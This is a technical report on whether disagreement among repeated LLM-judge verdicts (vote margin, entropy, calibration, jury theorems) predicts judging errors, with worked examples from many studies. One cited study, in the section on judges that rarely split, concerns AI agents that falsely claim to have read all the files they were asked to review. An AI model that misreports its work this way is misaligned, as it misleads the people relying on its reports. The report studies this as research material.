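# Vote Margin Across Repeated LLM-Judge Verdicts as a Predictor of Judging Error

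## Why ask the same judge the same question many times?

An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluates text, usually written by another language model. It receives a question with one or more answers and returns a verdict. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same judge can return different verdicts on the same input. Researchers have tried to use this variation by running the judge several times on each item, counting each run as one vote, and looking at how close the vote was.

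*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced 80 two-turn questions for testing chat assistants. One of them asks for f(2) when f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14. The answer is 32 − 18 − 14 = 0. Suppose that answer A gives 0 in one terse line, while answer B sets out every step neatly but turns the last minus into a plus and gets 28. Suppose also that a judge compares them ten times and picks B in seven runs and A in three. The majority verdict is wrong. Someone who saw a single run would probably have seen B win and had no reason to doubt it. Someone who saw all ten would know that the runs disagreed, and might have checked the arithmetic. The hope is that wrong verdicts are generally more common among close votes than among lopsided ones.

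### What a judge returns, and who uses it

Zheng and colleagues named the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and described the two formats that are still the most common. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to a question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it sees one answer and scores it. In a sample grading prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge must write out its reasoning and then rate the answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity.

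A pairwise verdict can look decisive even when the judge gives the two answers nearly equal grades. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of good answers, both by grading them and by comparing them directly. The average grades of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points on a ten-point scale for one judge and 0.36 for the other, but both judges still picked winners in the direct comparisons.

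Benchmarks are the most visible use of these verdicts. In Arena-Hard, for example, a judge compares each model's answers to 500 prompts with those of a fixed baseline model, and the win rates determine the ranking. Developers also use verdicts as rewards in training, where a wrong verdict pushes the model in the wrong direction. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, mentions two other uses, classifying content in live products and overseeing other models. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), judges read the records of failed agent runs and name the step where each run went wrong.

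How much a single bad verdict matters depends on how the verdict is used. A ranking averages over hundreds of items, so much of the noise cancels. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran the same benchmarks ten times with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, and the same models made the top one, top three and top five every time. With two Claude Sonnet judges, however, the top three or top five changed between roughly half of the pairs of runs. A warning sign on an individual verdict is most useful for a monitor that clears or blocks a single action, because the monitor has nothing to average over.

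### Why the runs differ

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It gives every candidate token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the software then draws the next token with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T* is the temperature. If two tokens have chances of 70% and 30% at temperature 1, they have 84% and 16% at temperature 0.5, and 60% and 40% at temperature 2. As the temperature goes to 0 the leading token wins every time. OpenAI's GPT models accept values from 0 to 2. *Judge AI* (2026), which put such a model in the role of a courtroom judge, used 0.7, a common choice in academic work.

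A judge that answers only "A" or "B" samples its verdict in a single draw. Many judges reason in writing first, and a token drawn early in that reasoning can determine the verdict. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, took answers from GPT-3.5, swapped in likely alternatives at each token, and let the model finish the text many times from there. At some tokens, the swap changed the final answer. In their simplest example, which asks who the British head of state is, the earlier text nearly determines the name. Reasoning that gives the current year as 2021 ends with Queen Elizabeth, and reasoning that gives it as 2024 ends with King Charles.

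The same thing could happen with f(2). A run that miscopies the last term as "+14" while checking answer B will find no mistake and confidently prefer B. A run that copies the term correctly will catch the error and also give a confident verdict.

The whole run has to be repeated because the probability of the final token can hide the judge's uncertainty. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured the spread of the probabilities that a judge gives to its possible verdicts. When GPT-4o ranked pairs of answers on the RewardBench benchmark, the average standard deviation was 0.065 without written reasoning and 0.002 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Once the judge had written out one line of reasoning, the final token showed almost no doubt. *Jagged Judges* adds that many providers of frontier models no longer reveal token probabilities,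 and that models asked to state their own confidence tend to overstate it. Repeating the run requires no special access, but it costs more and, according to the same study, still carries some of the overconfidence.

A judge's verdicts can vary even at temperature 0, which should make all runs identical. In a pilot, Ayyagari ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on each of 50 Arena-Hard items at temperature 0. The ten runs agreed on 40 of the items and split on the other 10. Ayyagari suspects that the system serving the model causes this variation, but has not tested this. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions can change a result slightly, and that order depends on which other requests the hardware is processing at the same time. Some models also send each token through only part of the network, and which part can depend on those other requests.

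Yagubyan's two judges compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1, and on average 13.3% and 13.9% of the votes went against the majority. At temperature 0 the figures fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Each judge was unanimous on roughly a third of the 29 questions, but on 8 others more than a fifth of its votes went against the majority. Disagreement was probably higher because Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality and randomized the order of the two answers between runs. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from answer order rather than sampling.

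(Published "flip rates" are hard to compare. Yagubyan counts the votes against the majority, so a 7 to 3 split scores 30%. Ayyagari counts the pairs of runs that disagree, which for the same split is 21 pairs out of 45, or 47%.)

Newer judges seem more likely to give the same verdict when asked again. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, GPT-6 judges named the same faulty step in all three passes on most of 20 agent runs, while GPT-5.5 and the older o3 did so on fewer than half. This consistency helps anyone who wants stable verdicts, but it leaves fewer split votes to learn from.

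### Repeatability, accuracy and calibration

A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. Measuring this consistency, called repeatability, doesn't require knowing the right answers. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match a reference label, the answer used to score the judge. That label can be a checkable fact, such as f(2) = 0, or a human preference.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges at temperature 0 and found that a judge can give highly repeatable verdicts that are often wrong. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, had the highest repeatability among the judges tested for it, at 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs with objectively correct labels, it matched only 64.5% of the labels, where coin flips would match about half. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a repeatability of about 0.98 and matched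 96.4%. Qwen's errors came partly from a strong preference for one of the two answer positions. A judge that always picks the first answer will vote unanimously even when it is wrong.

Runs can also become noisier without the judge becoming less accurate overall. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) had Qwen3-32B judge how well AI agents called their tools, at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. Its agreement with the reference moved by at most 0.6 percentage points. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge graded 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of the five scores for one response rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, yet the average scores ranked the responses equally well, with a rank correlation of about 0.88 at every temperature. Temperature can therefore change how split the votes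 are with little effect on how often the judge is right, so a 7 to 3 vote at one temperature may not indicate the same chance of error as a 7 to 3 vote at another.

*Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, 2024) explains calibration with the example of a model that reports 90% confidence. If the model is well calibrated, it is right about nine times out of ten when it does so. Repeated votes provide a confidence figure even if the judge is never asked for one. If seven votes out of ten agree, the majority verdict has a vote share of 70%, which can be treated as the judge's confidence. That figure is calibrated if the majority is right on 70% of all items with a 7 to 3 vote, but repeated voting does not guarantee this.

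### A better verdict, or a warning?

One reason to ask the same judge ten times is to take the majority verdict, which may be more accurate than a single run. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of LLM judges, lists this among several ways of using extra computation on a judgment. The gains can be modest. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three models decide whether summaries were faithful to their source articles. Taking the majority of three runs raised Qwen 3's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on faithful and unfaithful summaries) from 79.4% to 80.6%, and Llama 3.1's from 59.1% to 61.4%.

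The other reason to repeat the question is to measure the vote margin, the gap between the leading verdict and the runner-up, and use it to decide whether to trust the result. A developer can accept verdicts with a wide margin and send those with a narrow one to a human or a stronger judge. The rest of this report is about whether the margin predicts judging errors well enough to be used this way.

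Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the other. In the f(2) example, majority voting makes the result worse. A single run has some chance of picking the right answer, but if the judge really does pick the wrong one seven times in ten, adding votes makes the wrong verdict more likely to win. The margin would still have been a warning. We also can't tell from a one-point gain from majority voting whether the remaining errors are among the split votes or the unanimous ones.

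### How to score a warning sign

The most practical measure is the error rate among accepted verdicts. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts, 150 of them wrong, and a developer accepts only those decided by 9 to 1 or better. If 600 verdicts qualify and 30 of those are wrong, the error rate falls from 15% to 5%. Someone still has to deal with the other 400, so the error rate means little without the share of verdicts accepted.

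AUROC measures how well a score ranks wrong verdicts as riskier than right ones, without needing a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong verdict ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a lower vote share means more risk, and two wrong verdicts have shares of 60% and 90% while three right ones have 70%, 80% and 100%. The wrong verdict at 60% ranks as riskier than all three right ones, and the one at 90% ranks as riskier than only the right one at 100%. The ranking is therefore correct for 4 of the 6 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.67.

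Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far confidence is from accuracy. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, who drew ten votes per item at temperature 0.7, give the usual formula:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the *n* verdicts into *M* bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin *B*ₘ, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the verdicts. If half the verdicts have a confidence (vote share) of 90% and are right 70% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 60% and are right 60% of the time, the ECE is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0 = 0.10. The ECE depends somewhat on bin width, which is a known weakness.

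Radharapu and colleagues warn that doing well at telling right verdicts from wrong ones does not imply being well calibrated, or vice versa. Two invented judges show how much performance on the two can differ. Each gets 80 of 100 verdicts right.

The first judge is right on 80% of items. It splits 7 to 3 on every item it gets right and 6 to 4 on every item it gets wrong, so its AUROC is 1. Its calibration is poor, because its accuracy is 100% on the 7 to 3 verdicts and 0% on the 6 to 4 verdicts, which gives an ECE of 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36. The second judge splits 8 to 2 on everything and is right 80% of the time, so its ECE is 0. But its AUROC is 0.5, and a developer can only accept all its verdicts, with 20% errors, or accept none.

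The first judge is much more useful for deciding which items to escalate. A developer who tested it on a batch of items with known answers would soon learn that a 7 to 3 vote from this judge means its verdict is right, and could correct the confidence figures to match. The second judge's votes look the same whether it is right or wrong, so no correction based on the votes alone can separate its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

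## How is the vote margin computed, and how many votes does it need?

Computing a vote margin takes five steps:

1. Choose the judge model and its settings, and write the exact prompt, with the question and the answers in it.
2. Run the judge on that prompt *n* times.
3. Read the verdict off each output.
4. Count the votes for each verdict.
5. Report the majority verdict, along with its lead over the runner-up as a fraction of *n*.

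In the f(2) example, B got seven of the ten votes and A got three, so the majority verdict is B and the margin is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4.

The prompt has to stay the same because wording alone can change the majority verdict. Yagubyan wrote two prompts that asked for the same judgment in different words, then ran each 20 times on ten questions with both judges. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of question and judge. A margin therefore describes one judge with one prompt, and a reworded prompt needs new votes.

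Each run also has to generate a new response. Some systems cache responses and return the stored text when a request is repeated, which would look like perfect agreement. Norman and colleagues turned caching off before measuring repeatability.

Extracting the verdicts can also fail. Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked judges for a short explanation and a verdict in a fixed format. When Qwen3-Next-80B compared answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard exam benchmark, a quarter of its outputs contained no readable verdict, even at a temperature of 0.01. At that rate, ten runs would yield only seven or eight votes. Dropping the failed runs makes the margin less certain, but counting them as dissent would lower the margin because of bad formatting rather than the judge's uncertainty.

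### Vote share, margin, flip rate and entropy

The margin is one of several ways to summarize the same count. If the leading verdict gets *n*₁ of the *n* votes and the runner-up gets *n*₂, then

$$\text{share} = \frac{n_1}{n}, \qquad \text{margin} = \frac{n_1 - n_2}{n}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = 1 - \frac{n_1}{n}$$

The flip rate here is Yagubyan's. The share and the margin appear in work by Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, under the names "agreement" and "first-second distance". They sampled answers to reasoning questions rather than verdicts, but the formulas carry over. Their third measure uses normalized entropy,

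$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i$$

where *p*ᵢ is the fraction of votes for verdict *i* and *k* is the number of different verdicts that occurred. *H* is 1 when the votes are spread evenly over those verdicts. When all votes agree, the formula divides by zero, and *H* counts as 0. Lyu and colleagues use 1 − *H* as the confidence score, so that higher means more consistent.

With two options, the vote share, margin, flip rate and entropy all rank items in the same order of doubt, so they give the same AUROC. A 7 to 3 vote, for example, has a share of 0.7, a margin of 0.4, a flip rate of 0.3 and an entropy of 0.88, and each of these numbers determines the other three. The choice of measure does affect calibration, which depends on the values themselves. A margin of 0.4 doesn't mean a 40% chance of being right, so the share is a better starting point for reading the vote as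 a confidence.

With three options, the measures can disagree. The table shows five ways ten votes can split, with entropy scaled first by the number of distinct verdicts that occurred, as in the formula above, and then by all three options.

| Votes | Share | Margin | Flip rate | Entropy (verdicts that occurred) | Entropy (all three options) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–3–0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
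| 6–4–0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| 6–2–2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 5–5–0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 4–3–3 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

By vote share, 4–3–3 is the most doubtful result in the table, since six of the ten votes went against the winner. By margin, 5–5–0 is more doubtful, since the top two verdicts are tied. Entropy can give either ranking depending on how it is scaled, which is easy to miss when a paper reports only "normalized entropy". The margin seems the better measure of how easily a different verdict could have won, while the share is the better measure of how often a single run would contradict the winning verdict.

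### Tie verdicts

Many pairwise judges are allowed to declare a tie. The plain margin handles ties badly because it treats a tie as just another candidate, when it lies between the other two.

When ties count as a separate verdict, very different splits between A and B can have the same margin. If ten runs produce five votes for B, one for A and four ties, the runner-up is the tie and the margin is 0.1. The margin is also 0.1 with five votes for B, four for A and one tie, even though the judge now picks A almost as often as B. A simple fix is to count each tie as half a vote for each answer. The counts become 7 to 3 and 5.5 to 4.5, with margins of 0.4 and 0.1.

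Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, keep the ties separate instead. From *c*₊ votes for one answer, *c*₋ for the other and *c*₀ ties, they compute

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{c_+ + 1}{c_- + 1}, \qquad t = \log\frac{c_0 + 1}{n + 1}$$

so that *s* measures the lead among the runs that picked a winner and *t* measures how common ties were. A small model then converts *s* and *t* into probabilities for the three verdicts. It has to learn how to do this from items with known labels, and 5% of each test set was enough.

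On math pairs from the RewardBench 2 benchmark, with 12 votes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, this method matched 72.3% of the labels, compared with 63.5% for a plain majority vote. Going from 4 votes to 12 raised the method's score from 70.9% but lowered the majority vote's from 65.8%. On most of the tasks, using more than about 12 votes helped little. Part of the method's advantage probably comes from learning how readily a given judge declares ties, since "tie" was the correct label for some pairs in this test.

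How often a judge declares a tie depends heavily on the prompt. Dadkhahi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 336 pairs of translations that human raters had considered tied, using three slightly different prompts. The judge declared a tie 12.4% of the time with one prompt, 21.3% with another and 37.6% with the third. If ties count as a separate option, a small edit to the prompt can therefore widen or shrink the margin even when the answers being judged stay the same.

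### Graded scores

When a judge grades on a scale, the spread of its grades replaces the vote margin, because the margin ignores how far apart the grades are. Suppose five runs grade one answer 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9, and five runs grade another 2, 2, 5, 9 and 9. The margin is 0 in both cases because two grades tie for the lead with two votes each. But the judge graded the first answer much more consistently, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points compared with 3.1 for the second. A wide spread like the second is a warning that the judge's grade may be unreliable.

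The spread of repeated grades also shows whether a difference between two grades is larger than noise. Yagubyan's two judges graded every answer 50 times on a ten-point scale. Repeated grades of the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so a single grade has a margin of error of about ±1.2 points. Run-to-run noise made up 45% of the total variance in the grades.

The average gap between competing answers is at most 0.36 points. With roughly bell-shaped noise, a single grade for each answer would put the higher-rated one ahead only about two times in three.

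Some developers split a grade into pass-or-fail criteria, called a rubric. *RAR^2* (2026) uses repeated votes to find which criteria a judge can apply consistently. The judge checks several responses against one criterion, *K* times each. The method counts each response's passes and fits a Beta–Binomial model, in which each response has its own pass probability and each vote is a random draw with that probability. The model estimates *φ*, the correlation between two votes on the same response. When *φ* is near 1, each response nearly always passes or nearly always fails, and when it is near 0, repeated votes on one response differ as much as votes on different responses.

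*RAR^2* defines reliability as the part of the variance in average verdicts that comes from stable differences between responses. Under this model it works out to

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{K\varphi}{1 + (K-1)\varphi}$$

With *φ* = 0.5, three votes give a reliability of 0.75 and ten votes give 0.91. Reliability describes a criterion across many responses, so a developer can use it to decide whether to drop a vague criterion, but not to identify which individual verdicts to doubt.

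### When the verdict is a single token

If a judge answers with just "A" or "B", each vote is a random draw from the probabilities that the model gives to the two tokens, and the winning answer's share of the votes estimates the larger probability. If the probability of B is 0.7, the share from ten votes has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/10), or about 0.14. Reducing that to 0.05 takes 84 votes. The model computes the probability on every run, so one run gives the exact figure if the provider reveals token probabilities.

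Li and colleagues point out that temperature rescales these probabilities without changing their order. A single-token judge therefore has the same most likely verdict at every temperature, and only the margin changes. If a judge writes out its reasoning first, its most likely verdict can change too, because temperature also affects which arguments it writes.

For reasoning judges, token probabilities are a poor substitute for repeated votes because the probability of the final token reflects so little uncertainty. Weighting each vote by its probability therefore added little, so Dadkhahi and colleagues counted votes equally. Sampling can also substitute for probabilities that a provider hides. Haldar and Hockenmaier describe how G-Eval, an early grading method, sampled GPT-4 20 times at temperature 1 and combined the scores according to their probabilities.

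### What ten votes can settle

If a judge kept running on the same prompt, the fraction of votes for B would settle at some long-run value. Ten votes locate that value only roughly. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express how roughly:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the observed share of votes for B and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For a judge with two options, it gives these ranges:

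| Votes for B and A | Observed share for B | 95% interval for the long-run share |
|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 1.00 | 0.44 to 1 |
| 7–3 | 0.70 | 0.40 to 0.89 |
| 8–2 | 0.80 | 0.49 to 0.94 |
| 9–1 | 0.90 | 0.60 to 0.98 |
| 10–0 | 1.00 | 0.72 to 1 |
| 21–9 | 0.70 | 0.52 to 0.83 |

A 7 to 3 vote for B is compatible with a judge that picks B in 89% of runs, but also with one that picks A in 60% of them. The margin could therefore be anywhere from −0.21 to 0.78, so the vote doesn't settle which answer the judge prefers, let alone which is better. An 8 to 2 vote also falls just short of settling the judge's preference. Even a 10 to 0 vote is compatible with a judge that would pick the other answer in a quarter of its runs.

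Small samples also make judges look more decided than they are, because the majority verdict is whichever side is ahead. A judge that effectively flips a fair coin has an average margin of about 0.25 over ten votes, and its votes split 7 to 3 or wider about a third of the time.

The number of votes needed depends on how close the judge's long-run preference is to an even split. If the judge picks B in 80% of runs, 7 votes are enough for the majority to be B 95% of the time. If it picks B in 70% of runs, that takes about 15 votes, and at 60% it takes about 65. Nobody knows beforehand which items are close, so Yagubyan recommends a first pass of 5 to 10 votes on every item, then 20 to 50 votes on those that look borderline. That seems sensible, although a first pass of five will miss some borderline items by chance.

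### Fifty votes per question

Yagubyan's data show that some questions need many more votes than others. The mean flip rate was about 14% for both judges, but the medians were only 4% and 6%, because a minority of the questions produced most of the disagreement. When Yagubyan averaged the two judges, 14 questions had a mean flip rate of 2.9% and the other 15 had a mean of 23.6%. Questions about general knowledge and role-play rarely flipped, while coding, writing and reasoning questions flipped often. The highest flip rate was 56%, for GPT-4.1-mini on a reasoning question. The winning verdict there had only 22 of the 50 votes, which was possible only because the judge could declare ties.

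To find out how many votes are enough, Yagubyan repeatedly drew *K* votes at random from the 50 and checked whether their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single vote matched 86.6% of the time. On average, it took 3 votes to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%. But the stable half of the questions needed only 3 votes to reach 95%, while the unstable half didn't reach it even with 50.

Yagubyan shuffled the answer order between runs, so a judge that always picks the first answer would split about 25 to 25 without any randomness of its own. Someone who keeps the order fixed may therefore see fewer split votes and need fewer votes for a stable majority.

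This test used the judge's own 50-vote verdict as the target. Yagubyan calls mismatches with that target "incorrect outcomes" and estimates that a 100-question benchmark judged once per question would contain about 14 of them. They are better described as unstable outcomes, because the study had no reference labels to show which verdicts were correct. Even the 50-vote verdict is uncertain on the closest questions. Yagubyan calculates that an answer needs at least 33 of the 50 votes for its lead to differ significantly from what coin flips would produce.

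### What temperature does to the votes

To measure the effect of temperature over a wide range, Li and colleagues ran judges ten times at each of six settings, from 0.01 to 3. They used 350 items from MT-Bench with human labels, and 150 from MMLU-Pro, mostly to test harder reasoning, for which GPT-5.4 supplied the labels. They measured consistency as the share of consecutive runs that gave the same verdict. These are the results for two judges that compared pairs of MT-Bench answers:

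| Judge | Temperature | Consistency | Agreement with human labels | Unreadable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B, with written reasoning | 0.01 | 94% | 59% | 4% |
| | 1 | 90% | 59% | 6% |
| | 3 | 66% | 53% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B, verdict only | 0.01 | 100% | 59% | 0% |
| | 1 | 99% | 59% | 0% |
| | 3 | 93% | 58% | 0% |

As the temperature rose from 0.01 to 1, both judges became slightly less consistent and neither became less accurate. At 3, well above the usual range, Qwen's outputs began to degrade. Across all their conditions, Li and colleagues estimate that temperatures of 1.5 and above lowered consistency by 10 to 17 percentage points and agreement by only 1 to 3. They attribute much of the lost agreement to unreadable outputs.

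Some measures of instability hardly respond to temperature. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how unstable judges' preferences were within pairs of answers. On its harder test set, a small Qwen3 model scored 0.379 at temperatures of both 0.1 and 0.9. A score this flat probably reflects something other than sampling noise, so it can't replace the vote margin.

Haldar and Hockenmaier offer only thin evidence for their conclusion that turning sampling off makes judges less accurate. On the task of spotting unfaithful summaries, their three judges scored 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points lower with sampling off than in the average single run with it on, but single runs varied by about as much from one to the next. Turning sampling off does clearly give up the gain from voting. For DeepSeek-R1, a majority of three sampled runs was right 72.3% of the time, against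 69.3% with sampling off.

Some variation also remains at temperature 0. Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges for this, and their repeatability averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on the harder JudgeBench. In Yagubyan's test at temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini changed its verdict on 7 of the 29 questions, and on one of them the votes split evenly.

Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found both problems in a real safety test. Japan's AI Safety Institute publishes software that uses a language model to grade other models' responses as pass or fail. The software never set the grader's temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. On borderline items, up to about half of 20 identical runs disagreed. Setting the temperature to 0 helped, but one or two of seven borderline items still changed verdict between runs, even when Tamba forced the model to always take the most likely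 token.

Tamba also notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer accept a temperature setting. When these models are used as judges, the provider's settings determine how much their verdicts vary. This makes margins harder to compare between judges, and the provider could change those settings without notice.

### Judges that rarely split

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to review large sets of files, then checked whether the agents' reports were honest about how much they had read. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the agent in each of 774 incomplete reviews had admitted the gap, left it unmentioned or falsely claimed to have read everything. Smyth and colleagues collected eight votes on each review, using identical input each time.

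The judge was unanimous on 705 of the 774 reviews, or 91.1%. The average vote share was 0.977, which implies that the 69 split votes averaged about 6 to 2. In 43 of those 69, the votes were split between a false claim and an omission. This is a fine distinction, since both count as misleading in the study's main result, so one would expect some disagreement in those cases.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) reports similar rates for GPT-5.5, which judged whether responses met individual rubric criteria. Three votes agreed on 91.9% to 92.9% of items, depending on the dataset, and on 96.2% on average in a larger sample. Votes disagreed more often on criteria that only some responses met, where two votes on the same item agreed 88.9% of the time, compared with 94.9% overall.

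Older judges on other tasks give different verdicts across repeated runs far more often. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's experiments, Qwen 3, the most consistent of three judges on MT-Bench, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of items. We can't attribute all of the difference to better models, because choosing between two chatbot answers is a vaguer task than checking one criterion.

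Unanimity also becomes less likely as the number of votes grows. Suppose a judge departs from its usual verdict on an item in 5% of runs. Three votes will be unanimous 86% of the time, eight votes 66% of the time and 50 votes only 8% of the time. With three votes and two options, the margin can only be 1 or 0.33, so it shows only whether the votes were unanimous, and they often will be even when the judge's verdicts vary somewhat across runs.

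When a judge rarely splits, most of its verdicts have the same margin, so the margin can't be used to rank them. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts, 100 of them wrong, and splits on 90 items. If 40 of the 90 split verdicts are wrong, compared with 60 of the 910 unanimous ones, a split is a strong warning of error. The AUROC is still only about 0.67, because so many pairs of right and wrong verdicts are tied at a margin of 1. A developer who escalates every split escalates only 9% of the items and lowers the error rate among the accepted verdicts from 10% to 6.6%. But 60 of the 100 errors are still accepted, and no stricter cut-off on the margin could separate them from the correct unanimous verdicts.

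## When should a close vote mean a likely error, in theory?

The oldest theory of vote margins comes from the study of juries. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered voters choosing independently between two answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same chance *p*, above one half, of being right. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, larger groups are then more likely to decide correctly, and the chance approaches certainty as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes this theorem as the first and simplest of its kind.

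Condorcet also gave a formula for the chance that a particular majority is right, which List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, derives from Bayes' theorem. Suppose *h* voters pick the winning answer and *k* pick the other. If the winning answer is right, the probability of this vote is proportional to *p*ʰ(1 − *p*)ᵏ. If it is wrong, the probability is proportional to *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ʰ. Dividing one by the other and taking the logarithm gives

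$$\log\frac{P(\text{majority right})}{P(\text{majority wrong})} = (h-k)\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This assumes that each answer was equally likely to be correct before the vote. Otherwise, the right-hand side also includes the log of the prior odds.

With *p* = 0.7, a 6 to 4 vote gives odds of about 5 to 1 that the majority is right, a 7 to 3 vote gives about 30 to 1, and a 10 to 0 vote gives about 4,800 to 1. These odds depend only on the difference in votes. List points out that a 507 to 493 vote is therefore stronger evidence than a 12 to 0 vote, since its lead is 14 votes rather than 12.

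If ten runs of an LLM judge behaved like ten jurors, close votes would often be wrong and unanimous votes almost never would be, so the vote margin would be an excellent predictor of error.

### Why one judge is not a jury

Condorcet's theorem assumes that votes are independent given the correct answer. Repeated runs of a judge meet only a weaker condition, which is that they are independent given the item (the exact question and answers). Each item has its own probability *q* that a single run matches the reference label. In the f(2) example, the judge picks the wrong answer seven times in ten, so *q* is 0.3. On an easier question, the same judge might have a *q* of 0.99.

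Suppose a judge is right in 73% of its runs overall, and its first run on some item is wrong. In the jury model, the second run still has a 73% chance of being right. For a real judge, the first mistake is evidence that it tends to get this item wrong, so the second run has less than a 73% chance of being right.

More votes on an item give a better estimate of how often the judge picks each answer, but they don't show which answer is correct. If the judge picks B in 70% of a thousand runs, then *q* is about 0.7 if B is correct and about 0.3 if A is correct. With two options, enough votes will make the majority right if *q* is above one half and wrong if it is below. Determining which side of one half *q* is on requires a reference label.

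Romeijn and Atkinson (2009), in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, treat *p*, the probability that a juror is right, as unknown. They compare a 10 to 0 verdict with a 56 to 44 verdict. Under Condorcet's formula, the 56 to 44 verdict is more likely to be correct because its lead is 12 votes rather than 10, but they find this suspicious. A close vote suggests that the case is hard and that each juror is therefore not much better than a coin flip.

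They therefore treat every value of *p* between 0.5 and 1 as equally likely before the vote. In this model, the 10 to 0 verdict has a 0.05% chance of being wrong and the 56 to 44 verdict has a chance of about 12%. This supports the intuition behind the vote margin, since the proportion of votes now matters as well as the lead. But this result depends on *p* never being below one half. If *p* were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, every verdict would have a 50% chance of being wrong.

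### The error rate at each margin

Let *f*(*q*) be the density of *q* across items, so that *f* is high at values of *q* that many items share. For a vote of *h* to *k*, with *h* the larger, the chance that the majority is wrong is

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid h,k)=\frac{\int q^k(1-q)^h f(q)\,dq}{\int \left[q^k(1-q)^h+q^h(1-q)^k\right]f(q)\,dq}$$

The numerator counts the items where the judge voted *k* times for the right answer and *h* times for the wrong one. The denominator adds to that count the items where the judge voted *h* times for the right answer and *k* times for the wrong one.

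With many votes, the formula becomes much simpler. A margin of *m* means that the leading verdict has a share of (1 + *m*)/2. If that verdict is right, *q* must be close to (1 + *m*)/2, and if it is wrong, *q* must be close to (1 − *m*)/2. Only the density at those two points matters:

$$\text{error rate at margin } m = \frac{f\!\left(\frac{1-m}{2}\right)}{f\!\left(\frac{1+m}{2}\right)+f\!\left(\frac{1-m}{2}\right)}$$

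For votes that split 80 to 20, for instance, we compare the number of items with *q* near 0.2 to the number with *q* near 0.8. If four times as many are near 0.8, the error rate is 20%.

The margin is useful only if items with a low *q* become rarer, relative to items at 1 − *q*, as *q* falls further below 0.5. For example, there must be fewer items at 0.1 for each item at 0.9 than there are items at 0.4 for each item at 0.6. Whether this holds depends on the judge and the items, and probability theory does not guarantee it.

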